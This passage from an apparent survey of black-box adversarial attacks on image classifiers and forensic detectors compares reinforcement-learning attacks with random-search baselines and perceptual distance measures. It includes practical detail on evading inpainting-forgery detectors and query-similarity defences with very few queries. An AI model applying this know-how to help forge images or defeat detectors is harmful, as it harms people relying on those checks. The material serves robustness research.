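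At the same L2 distance, RL Max Loss beat Square in four of the six cases and lost in two. Its success rate averaged 48%, compared with 45% for Square, and its successful attacks took an average of 298 queries, compared with 304. Domico and colleagues highlight RL Min Norm's attack on VGG-16 with SVHN, which had 17% more success than Square with 31% fewer queries. However, it changed the images by an L2 distance of 0.42, 40% more than Square was allowed. In the same case, RL Max Loss kept to Square's limit, and its success rate was 12 points higher than Square's with 7% fewer queries.

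The other two baselines did worse. Bandits succeeded on 8% to 47% of images and HopSkipJumpAttack on 12% to 38%, but HopSkipJumpAttack uses only the predicted label, so it had less information than the agents.

RL Min Norm's distances vary widely because only the reward limits them. On CIFAR-10, the same reward weight produced an average distance of 0.35 against ResNet-50 and 0.12 against ViT-B/16, where the attack lost most of its success. Domico and colleagues conclude that the agent struggles to reduce queries and distortion together when it has to learn both from the reward. A hard limit on distortion avoids this problem because the program enforces it, so the agent doesn't have to learn it.

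None of the query counts include training. In the early version, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and a typical successful episode took 600 queries or more, so training probably took around three million queries. RL Max Loss saved at most 91 queries per successful attack compared with Square, on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. If training that agent took even one million queries, the attacker would need about 11,000 successful attacks to save as many queries as training used. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long period to avoid notice, or train against a substitute classifier, but they test neither approach. Adapting a trained policy to a new classifier could spread the training queries over several targets, but they leave this to future work.

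### An actor with 784 outputs

An earlier attack, *AutoAttacker* by Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, also carried its experience from one image to the next. It used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The actor outputs a single perturbation, with one number for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, instead of a probability distribution. The critic is a neural network that predicts the value of that perturbation. Because it is differentiable, the actor can follow its gradient with respect to the pixels. The critic thus substitutes for the hidden classifier, as Phan and colleagues' U-Net does for a hidden image processor.

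In the targeted test, the attack had to make the classifier read each digit as the next one, with at most 100 steps per image. It succeeded on 6% of images at an L∞ limit of 0.3 and on 44% at 0.4. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, achieved 100% at 0.3. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 73.4% of images at 0.4. A limit of 0.4 is very loose for MNIST, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image the same plain grey.

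AutoAttacker's successful attacks took only 11 to 55 queries on average, but this average excludes failed attacks. In the targeted attacks, the program also added random noise that pointed from the original image towards a randomly chosen picture of the target digit. At the first step, this noise alone moves each pixel about halfway towards that picture before any limit applies. The agent may therefore have contributed little to some of the fast successes, and there is no test of the noise without the agent.

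Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call the results preliminary and describe what went wrong. If the noise isn't varied enough, the actor keeps producing similar perturbations and the critic learns nearly the same value for all of them, so the critic's gradient gives the actor no useful direction for improvement. They note that standard control tasks for such agents rarely have more than 20 continuous actions, compared with 784 here. A pipeline with ten settings is well within that range, so the same method might work better on filters than on pixels.

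### An agent for each pixel

*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (2025) presents RFPAR, an attack in which an agent changes a limited number of scattered pixels to fool object detectors as well as classifiers.

*Query-efficient Attack for Black-box Image Inpainting Forensics via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on programs that detect inpainting, the use of software to fill in a missing or deleted part of a photograph. The detector returns a mask marking the pixels it classifies as filled in, and the attacker tries to keep the filled pixels out of that mask.

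The RLGC attack treats each pixel as a separate agent, but all the agents share one neural network. At each step, an agent changes each of its pixel's three colour values by −1, 0 or +1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which gives 27 possible actions. Each agent's reward is a weighted increase in the mask's squared error at its pixel, minus a weighted increase in squared distortion there.

As printed, the attack's reward subtracts the new error from the old one, so an agent would earn more by making the detector more accurate. The weight may be negative, which would reverse the sign, or the equation may contain a mistake.

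Separate rewards largely remove the need to work out which of many thousands of pixels raised a single score. A mask from a 224-by-224-pixel image contains 50,176 values, while a classifier returns one list of class probabilities for the whole image. The separation isn't perfect, because changing a pixel can also affect the detector's output for neighbouring pixels.

The agents trained against the detector IID-Net. An attack takes at least two steps and ends once a further step lowers the detector's F1 score by no more than 0.02. F1 combines the share of inpainted pixels that the detector finds with the share of its marked pixels that are inpainted, and a perfect mask scores 100%. The attacker can compute F1 because they know which part of the picture they altered. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for 5,500 test images. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a white-box attack and was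 limited to 4 levels per colour value. Square was limited to 50 levels and 250 queries.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM | Square | RLGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li-Net | 71.71 | 25.92 | 31.34 | 24.45 |
| IID-Net | 84.85 | 22.40 | 52.82 | 21.33 |
| Yang-Net | 85.07 | 29.89 | 43.78 | 21.79 |

RLGC needed an average of 2.44 queries and never more than six. Using so few queries helps it evade a defence that recognises query attacks by the similarity of successive images. Mo and colleagues explain that this defence raises far too many false alarms if it is set to catch attacks of fewer than ten queries. RLGC also changed the images very little, with an average SSIM of about 0.98 and a PSNR of about 42.6 decibels, which is equivalent to a typical change of two levels per colour value.

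RLGC's narrow lead over FGSM doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats white-box attacks in general, because FGSM takes only one gradient step. The two attacks also cause different errors. FGSM makes IID-Net mark most of the picture as inpainted, which would arouse suspicion, while RLGC makes it mark most of the picture as original, which is what a forger wants.

Training the agents took about 25 hours on one graphics processor, and the figure of 2.44 queries excludes training. However, the agents can learn from few examples. Mo and colleagues trained them on 400 pictures from one inpainting program and tested them on pictures from that program and ten others. The agents reduced IID-Net's F1 score to between 22% and 26%, depending on which program supplied the training pictures. Agents trained on pictures from all eleven programs reduced it to 21%.

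## Comparisons of reinforcement learning with simpler methods

Reinforcement learning adds networks, settings and often a training phase to an attack. To justify the added complexity, it has to beat attacks that use random trial and error. Researchers most often compare it with two of these, the Square attack and SimBA, which both change pixels instead of applying filters.

### Two attacks that learn nothing

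*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) begins by covering the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full amount the limit allows. The attack then picks a square at a random position, gives its colour channels new full-strength changes, and keeps the result only if the classifier's margin for the correct class shrinks. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and each attempt takes one query.

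The Square attack stores only the best image it has found so far, but its design uses knowledge about the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to thin stripes, and they chose squares to suit the small filters in these networks. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that the Square attack has high success rates despite its random sampling and is part of AutoAttack, a well-known package for testing robustness.

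SimBA, introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), is simpler still. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as one colour value of one pixel or a broad wave pattern across the picture, and adds a small step in that direction. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it subtracts the step instead, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries.

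The directions are perpendicular and SimBA never uses one twice, so $T$ steps of size $\epsilon$ give an L2 distance of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. For example, a hundred steps of size 0.2 give a distance of at most 2. The drawback, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, is that each step changes the image only slightly and later steps can't undo a bad one.

### An actor-critic with one step and no state

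Krone and colleagues built their attack, RIBA, from soft actor-critic, a method that learns from stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for staying random. They train a new agent for every image. On CIFAR-10, the attack works as follows:

1. Draw a perturbation from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread for each of the image's 3,072 colour values.
2. Squash the numbers so that none exceeds the L∞ limit, add them to the image and query the classifier.
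3. Stop if the answer is wrong. Otherwise, store the perturbation with its reward, which is the margin in log-probabilities.
4. Update the critic 40 times on stored pairs.
5. Update the actor 120 times using the critic, then return to step 1.

Five random perturbations, each costing a query, fill the store at the start. The critic $Q$ learns to predict the reward $r$ of a perturbation $\delta$ by minimising $(Q(\delta)-r)^2$. The actor $\pi$ then maximises

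$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\pi}\big[Q(\delta) - \alpha\log\pi(\delta)\big],$$

where the second term is the bonus for randomness and $\alpha$ is its weight.

Because each agent attacks only one image, neither the actor nor the critic needs the image as an input. The actor is two lists of 3,072 numbers, and the critic is a small network with six hidden units.

### Why old queries save new ones

REINFORCE and NES use each query for one update and then discard it, because their gradient estimates average over samples from the current policy. RIBA can keep and reuse its queries because the classifier doesn't change during the attack, so a stored perturbation would still earn the same reward, whichever policy produced it.

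Suppose an attacker tunes only a brightness shift and has tried −0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, with margins of −1.8, −0.9 and −0.3. A critic that fits a straight line to these points predicts a margin of zero at 0.04, so the attacker can next try a value just above that. The attacker uses the critic to decide which way to change the shift, without querying the classifier again.

With 3,072 values and a few dozen queries, the critic can't learn every slope correctly, but a rough direction is often enough. Ilyas and colleagues showed this with only about 60% of a gradient's signs correct. If the critic is badly wrong, the next query adds a correction to the store.

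Krone and colleagues' tests give limited support to their claim that repeated updates are the main reason for RIBA's efficiency. Raising the number of actor updates per query from 20 to 120 reduced the average number of queries from 120 to 107, and going to 160 updates gave no further gain. They did not test a single update per query, which would have shown how much the repeated updates contribute.

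Removing the logarithm from the reward had a much larger effect, raising the average from 107 queries to 579. Suppose a confident classifier gives a rival class a probability of 0.00001, and a perturbation doubles that probability. The plain margin barely changes, but the log-margin rises by about 0.69, so the critic can learn from the change. A random search could use the same score, though an attack that only checks whether the score improved would benefit less.

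### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square and SimBA on the same images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The L∞ limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Classifier | Attack | Success (%) | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81 | 233 | 116 |
| | Square | 100 | 147 | 67 |
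| | RIBA | 100 | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8 | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square | 99.6 | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2 | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4 | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square | 99.9 | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100 | 311 | 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA needs about a quarter fewer queries than Square by either measure. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on CIFAR-10 but left the other attacks at their published settings. SimBA is at a further disadvantage because Guo and colleagues designed it for L2 distance.

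The ImageNet results are mixed. On Inception-v3, Square's median query count is less than half of RIBA's, probably because its opening stripes fool many convolutional networks almost immediately. RIBA does better on the hardest 5% of images, where it averages 2,069 queries and Square averages 2,779.

On the vision transformer, RIBA has a lower median than Square, but its average is 52% higher, so some images must take RIBA very long. The opposite happened on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues emphasise the median, which describes a typical image, but the average determines how long an attacker needs to process a thousand images.

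RIBA also searches a smaller space on ImageNet. It learns a 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the picture, so it still sets only 3,072 values. Krone and colleagues did not try random noise or a genetic algorithm at the same reduced size, so some of RIBA's efficiency may come from the coarse pattern.

Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD did with full access to the gradients. The test didn't include Square, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning has an advantage over random search on robust networks.

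RIBA can submit several perturbations at once, which helps when each exchange with a remote service is slow. With batches of eight, it needed an average of 24 exchanges instead of 107, but these used about 192 queries in total. Population methods can also batch queries for a single image, although Krone and colleagues describe this as unique to RIBA. The genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues can submit its 70 candidates together, and the particle swarm in R²BA can batch its candidates too.

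### When training in advance pays off

Krone and colleagues left pre-trained agents such as RLAB out of their comparison. They argue that these agents serve a different goal, since a black-box attack normally treats each image independently and is designed to use as few queries as possible.

The objection is sound for an attacker with one image, but with many images the savings can repay the training. If training takes $T$ queries and lowers the cost per image from $c_0$ to $c_1$, the agent breaks even after

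$$N = \frac{T}{c_0 - c_1}$$

images. With 200,000 training queries and a fall from 400 to 200 queries per image, $N$ is 1,000.

| Images attacked | Queries with training | Queries without training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 220,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,200,000 | 4,000,000 |

According to Guo and colleagues, Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 image queries in 2019. At that price, training would cost $300 and save 30 cents on each image.

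The break-even point depends heavily on the attack the agent replaces. If a better random search needed only 250 queries per image, the agent would save 50 queries per image and would have to attack 4,000 images to make up for the queries used in training. If the target's owner replaced the classifier after 500 images, an agent that had to train again from scratch would never break even.

Transfer between models could reduce the resources that reinforcement learning needs. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists such transfer and real-time attacks among the advantages of its method, which uses only the target's predicted labels. Domico and colleagues suggest training on a substitute classifier, which could also reduce the resources needed. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that the query savings from substitute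 models don't account for training those models, which is particularly demanding for ImageNet.

RLAB's published average of 178 queries leaves out its agent's training, as do the averages for Domico and colleagues' agents.

### One filter for every image

An attacker who has the weights of a similar classifier may be able to avoid both queries and reinforcement learning. Warnecke and Rieck learn one small filter and apply it to every image. At each position, the filter multiplies a pixel and its neighbours by fixed weights and adds the result to the original pixel:

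$$x'_p = x_p + \sum_j k_j\, x_{p+j}.$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image, $j$ runs over the nine places in a 3×3 window, and $k_j$ is the weight for place $j$. Each colour channel has its own filter, so there are 27 weights in all.

The weights have ordinary gradients because the output is linear in them. If we ignore clipping, the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\, x_{p+j}.$$

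To find the gradient for each filter weight, software multiplies the loss gradient at every pixel by the neighbouring pixel that the weight applies to, then adds up the products. Warnecke and Rieck average over many images and adjust the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which updates them after each small batch. They penalise large weights to limit the distortion. Applying the finished filter requires no gradients or queries, but learning it requires white-box access to some classifier.

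The learned weights help explain why a single filter can work on so many images. In one filter for ResNet-50, scaled so that its largest weight has size 1, the centre is −1.00, the four sides are about 0.80 and the corners are about −0.53. The nine weights add to only 0.10, so the filter hardly changes flat areas. On a fine checkerboard, where the sides are white and the other pixels black, the weighted sum is 3.21. The filter therefore alters edges and fine texture, which these networks rely on and nearly every photograph contains.

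Warnecke and Rieck tested the filters on 5,000 images at a PSNR of 20 decibels. The table gives success rates in per cent for different numbers of training images.

| Target | 3×3, 100 images | 3×3, 3,000 images | 5×5, 100 images | 5×5, 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 56 | 80 | 77 | 94 |
| ResNet-50 | 18 | 51 | 50 | 68 |
| Inception-V3 | 10 | 31 | 28 | 48 |

The abstract correctly gives a range of 30% to 80% for 3×3 filters. The introduction gives 45% to 94%, which roughly matches the results for 5×5 filters.

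On VGG-13, a fixed edge-detection filter with no training succeeded on 27% of images, and random noise at the same PSNR did slightly better. The learned filter succeeded on 80%, so the optimisation clearly helps on that network.

The filters also transfer between networks. At the same PSNR, a filter trained on a different network was 69% to 102% as successful as one trained on the target itself. An attacker could therefore train the filter on a public network and send each altered image to a hidden one without any trial queries.

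For a single target image, however, the filter is much weaker than a search. A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical change of 0.1 per colour value, twice the largest change Krone and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. Square fooled Inception-v3 on 99.6% of images within the tighter limit, compared with 31% for the 3×3 filter. The choice depends on whether the attacker can make a few hundred queries per image.

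Warnecke and Rieck describe their attack as a lower bound that more resource-intensive methods should beat. It is also a useful benchmark for reinforcement learning, since an agent that needs thousands of training queries to find a whole-image filter should at least outperform a filter learned by gradients on another network.

### An agent that failed to improve a text reader

In *Whispering to a Blackbox*, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026) tried to make synthetic images of blurred and damaged text easier to read for EasyOCR, a text-recognition system that they left unchanged. They measured the character error rate, the share of characters that the system gets wrong.

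An agent was first trained with PPO. It received the image and changed the pixels, and its reward was the reader's accuracy multiplied by the reader's confidence. After 100 hours on graphics processors, the agent's progress had stalled.

| Processing before the reader | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.772 |
| PPO agent | 0.720 |
| Best standard filter (CLAHE) | 0.714 |
| Samandarov and colleagues' final method | 0.691 |

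CLAHE increases contrast separately in different parts of the picture. The agent did slightly worse than CLAHE by Samandarov and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it did slightly better.

Their final method took about 60 hours. They trained a diffusion model, a network that cleans up an image in several steps, and ran it on 5,000 images with different random numbers. They kept the outputs that the reader handled better than the originals and trained the model to reproduce them. The last stage uses what they call a policy gradient, so the method that beat PPO also includes a form of reinforcement learning. This stage runs the reader three times on each of at least 225,000 training images, for a total of at least 675,000 evaluations.

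The paper concludes that PPO's failure was structural, because a single error rate doesn't show which pixels to change. The evidence for this is thin. The paper describes the PPO experiment in a few lines and doesn't report the network, the number of evaluations or any results with other settings. A poorly tuned agent could have stalled in the same way.

The result also carries over only partly to attacks, because helping a reader is much harder than confusing one. In the imitation stage, five random runs of five steps each gave 125,000 outputs, and only about 1,000 improved the reader's score. When Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting a step lowered the correct class's probability for 73% of random single-pixel directions and 98% of broad wave patterns. The two tests measure different things, but they suggest that useful changes are much more common in attacks.

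The lesson about the number of choices does apply to image-processing pipelines. The agent had to set values for 29,184 pixels, and a standard filter with a few settings did at least as well. Samandarov and colleagues did not train an agent to choose filters and their strengths, so the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning would have worked on that smaller problem.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

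Published results often can't show which method is better. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, criticises earlier surveys for drawing conclusions from results obtained in incompatible settings. A test of reinforcement learning on image pipelines would have to keep at least four things the same for every method it compares.

Every method in a comparison should have the same filters, strength ranges and permitted orders. RIBA adds coarse patterns, Square adds stripes and squares, and RLAB distorts tiny patches, so a difference in their results may come from the kind of distortion rather than the search method. A direct test would give a reinforcement learning agent, an evolutionary search and random sampling the same four operations and the same number of queries.

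Sarkar and colleagues compare RLAB's average number of queries with those of attacks that have different distance limits. Some must stay within an L2 distance of 5, two have distances above 16, and others limit the L∞ distance. The limit can greatly affect the number of queries. For Square on ResNet-50, Sarkar and colleagues list an average of 401 queries, while Li and Chen, who limited the change in each colour value to 0.05, measured 65.

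The query total for each method should include training, tuning, any ranking of patches and failed attacks. Failed attacks matter even when they are rare. On Inception-v3, RIBA averages 18 more queries than Square. If each failed attack used all 10,000 queries, counting them would raise the averages to about 320 queries per success for RIBA and 261 for Square, a difference of nearly 60.

All methods should attack the same images and classifiers, including some that were not used to tune any of the methods. The choice of network can favour one attack. Square, for example, needed a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3 but 102 on the vision transformer. An agent trained on one classifier should also be tested on others, and any queries used for further training should be added to its total.

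*SoK* also recommends comparing attacks by time, but Krone and colleagues report no running times. RIBA makes 160 updates for every query, or about 17,000 for an average attack on CIFAR-10, while Square makes none. RIBA's extra computation may be worthwhile for someone who pays for each query to a remote service, but a developer testing a classifier on their own machine might finish sooner with Square even when it needs more queries.

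## Measurements of the trade-off between success and visibility

Two attacks with the same success rate and query count can differ greatly in how noticeable they are to a viewer. Most of the experiments above measure visible change with a pixel distance such as L2 or L∞. These distances work well for faint noise but are unreliable for filters.

### Why pixel distances misjudge filters

Brightening a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$ if no values are clipped at the top of the range. Turning one two-by-two patch from black to white changes 12 values by 1, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$. The L2 distance for the brightening is about 11 times as large, although the brightening looks like slightly better lighting and the patch looks like a white speck.

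| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | 3-norm | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole image by 0.1 | 50,176 | 38.8 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Turn a 2×2 patch from black to white | 4 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1 |

The L∞ distance reverses the ranking of the patch and the brightening. The usual L2 limit of 5 allows two such patches but limits the brightening to about 0.013, or three levels out of 255. An L∞ limit of 0.05 rules out the patch but allows brightening by that amount. The choice of norm therefore determines, before the search begins, which filters an attacker can use.

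Pixel distance is an even worse measure of visibility for small movements. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly see a slight rotation or shift, though it can produce a large pixel distance. In a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes, a one-pixel shift reverses every value and gives an L2 distance of 388, the largest possible. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while adding little to the distance.

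Sharif, Bauer and Reiter examined whether such norms suit adversarial examples in 2018. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distances with just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes to an image that people can see. Pixel norms, $1-\text{SSIM}$ and distances between neural-network features all failed to match people's judgements. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, came closest, but its results still varied considerably. It is also larger for the brightening in the table than for the other change.

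Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) state in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* that the L0, L2 and L∞ distances do not correlate with human judgement. They collected people's ratings of adversarial images and used them to evaluate 15 other measures of image fidelity.

### How SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference respond

SSIM compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one window, it is

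$$\frac{2\mu\mu' + c_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average values in the original and the processed window, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance. The constants keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. For values between 0 and 1 they are usually $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$.

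A uniform brightness shift changes only the averages, so it affects only the first fraction. Noise and blur barely change the averages and affect the second fraction. The table gives SSIM for two mid-grey windows, a smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a textured one with 0.2.

| Operation | Smooth window | Textured window |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 0.1 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Noise with a variance of 0.0004 | 0.733 | 0.995 |
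| Blur that halves the contrast | 0.976 | 0.804 |

Noise lowers SSIM most in smooth areas such as sky, and blur lowers it most in textured areas such as grass. The brightness shift lowers SSIM only slightly in either, although its L2 distance over a whole picture is five times that of the noise. But in a nearly black window with an average pixel value of 0.05, the same shift lowers SSIM to 0.60.

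LPIPS, which compares neural-network features, agrees with human vision better than traditional measures do, according to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025). *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) measured how LPIPS changes with brightness and contrast on 1,000 photographs. A brightness factor of 0.5 halves every colour value, and a factor of 1 leaves the picture unchanged.

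| Factor | LPIPS, brightness | LPIPS, contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.318 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 1.25 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.121 |

Asghar and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that two images look similar if their LPIPS distance is below 0.2 and clearly different if it is above 0.3. By this rule, an attacker could halve or double an image's brightness and the result would still count as similar on average. Halving the brightness of one sample picture changed the pixel values by 50% but gave an LPIPS of only 0.127, although Asghar and colleagues describe the result as visibly quite bad. The fast gradient sign method gave a higher LPIPS of 0.245, even though it changed each colour value by just 0.05.

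A likely reason is that LPIPS rescales the features at each position to a standard length before comparing them. Halving the brightness weakens all edges by the same proportion, and the rescaling removes much of that change. Noise adds edges and blur removes fine ones, so both alter the pattern of features as well as its strength.

LPIPS can also understate the distortion caused by JPEG compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports low LPIPS values for JPEG images with significant artefacts. In the same tests, two versions of an attack both had an SSIM of about 0.96, but their LPIPS distances were 0.24 and 0.38.

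Colour-difference measures convert each pixel to a colour space such as CIELAB, or Lab, which has one axis for lightness ($L$), one from green to red ($a$) and one from blue to yellow ($b$). In its simplest form, the difference between two colours is

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}.$$

Brightening a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its lightness by about 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, so this measure registers a uniform brightness shift. Noise increases the measured difference at every pixel, and blur increases it mainly along edges. But the measure treats each pixel separately, so a smooth change in lighting and a coarse pattern of light and dark specks can have the same average difference.

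*Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way to protect photographs from software that turns them into fake videos. The method alters the pictures in Lab colour space. Its SSIM of 0.80 is the lowest of the six methods compared, while its LPIPS of 0.200 is third best. The paper attributes the low SSIM to colour changes that people notice less, but supports this with similarity scores rather than tests with human observers.

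### A weighted reward, a hard limit or a Pareto front

An attacker can balance success against distance with a weighted reward, such as the one with AEDescaptor's penalty $\beta$, or with a hard limit. The two-objective evolutionary attack uses a third common method, which is to search for the Pareto front, the set of settings where neither objective can be improved without worsening the other.

Suppose a search has found three pipelines, each with an average success rate and an average distance.

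| Pipeline | Success | Distance | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

All three are on the Pareto front, since more success always comes with more distance. But a weighted reward never selects B, because C beats it whenever $\lambda$ is below 2.25 and A beats it whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.5. A hard limit of 0.25 on distance would select B. An attacker who tries many values of $\lambda$ can therefore still miss useful compromises.

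The weight on the distance penalty is hard to choose in advance because its effect depends on the scale of both the success and distance terms. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026), a heavier distance penalty lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 99% to about 82%.

A hard limit is easier to state and enforce, but it controls only the distance measure it applies to. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing such detectors, uses three L∞ limits and reports the resulting LPIPS and SSIM. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

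| L∞ limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

At a limit of 16/255, many images must have an LPIPS below 0.2 and many others above 0.3, so the same limit produces very different amounts of measured distortion in different images. *RAID* does not call any of its images imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is low.

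Finding a whole Pareto front takes more queries than finding a single compromise. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) found a multi-objective search for patterns to overlay on images less tractable than a simpler procedure. They tested a grid of settings, kept the highest-quality images at each level of accuracy loss, fitted a line through them, and then concentrated on settings above the line.

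A person can also judge visibility in place of a distance measure. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's choices to guide a covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. The search produces 20 candidates per round, a person picks the five that look closest to the original, and the next round builds on those five. This avoids the flaws of distance formulas, but an agent that needs thousands of training episodes would require more judgments than people could reasonably give.

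### How an agent can exploit a weak measure

If the distance term penalises some kind of change too lightly, an agent that maximises its reward will tend towards that change. Suppose that halving the brightness and adding a gradient-sign pattern of 0.05 both raise the classifier's loss by 1, and that the penalty is 5 times LPIPS. Using the average distances that Asghar and colleagues measured, the darker picture scores $1 - 5 \times 0.114 = 0.43$ and the picture with the faint pattern scores $1 - 5 \times 0.245 \approx -0.23$, so the agent would learn to darken pictures.

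An L2 penalty would instead teach the agent to prefer the pattern to the darker picture. On a mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, halving the brightness produces an L2 distance of 97, while the pattern produces 19.4. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit, the darker picture scores −0.94 and the pattern scores 0.61. The agent's preferred filter may therefore depend more on the distance measure than on the classifier's weaknesses.

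Averaging SSIM over the whole image also lets an agent that chooses where to distort concentrate visible damage in a small area and still score well. With the usual 11×11-pixel window, destroying a 32×32-pixel square affects only about 3.5% of the windows in a 224×224-pixel image. Even if all of those windows score zero, the average stays at about 0.96, although a viewer would notice the square immediately. Requiring a minimum score for every window would prevent this.

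LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it directly. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts from pairs of images where the measures match people's judgement of which image is closer to a reference. Changes that people can't see often reverse the measures' ranking without changing people's. The experiment shows that the measures are fragile, but not that a filter agent would find what it needs, which is a visible change that scores as small.

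A weighted average of several visibility measures makes the reward only somewhat harder to exploit, because a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another. A separate limit for each measure is harder to exploit. A tester can also judge the final images with a measure that the reward did not include, and then show a sample of them to people.

### Unnoticed and natural-looking changes

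People can judge an altered picture by three standards. A change is unnoticed if viewers can't tell that the picture has been altered. A picture is natural-looking if it could pass as an ordinary photograph, even if it clearly differs from the original. It is recognisable if people can still name what it shows. A photograph at half brightness may look natural on its own but obviously dark beside the original. A picture with a grid printed over it is recognisable, but the change is noticeable and the picture doesn't look natural.

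*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) provides the strongest support for LPIPS as a measure of noticeability. Observers judged images from seven attacks at three strengths each, including attacks that recolour or warp pictures or alter their JPEG coefficients. LPIPS correlated well with how easily they spotted the changes. This is compatible with the brightness results, because a measure can do well across a set of attacks and still fail on one kind of filter outside that set. The paper also plots each attack's success rate against the share of its images that observers judged correctly, which shows the trade-off without using a distance formula.

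The question observers are asked strongly affects the result. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers viewed pairs of face photographs side by side and either chose the altered one or answered that both were the same. They gave 780 answers for each perturbation strength. They were correct 88.3% of the time at an L∞ limit of 16/255 and 35% of the time at 4/255, the latter being about what guessing among three answers would give.

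*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that answer questions about images, instead showed observers single images. They labelled 25 altered and 25 clean pictures as altered or clean. They identified 42% of the altered pictures when changes were limited to 16 levels out of 255, and 27.4% when the limit was 8 levels. The attacks and photographs differ from those in the face study, but the gap between the two studies' results is probably due in part to the face study's observers seeing the original. A website moderator usually doesn't have the original.

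These detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rate. If observers also label 42% of clean pictures as perturbed, they cannot tell the two apart. The paper reports that accuracy on clean pictures fell when the perturbation became weaker, which suggests that observers were guessing more.

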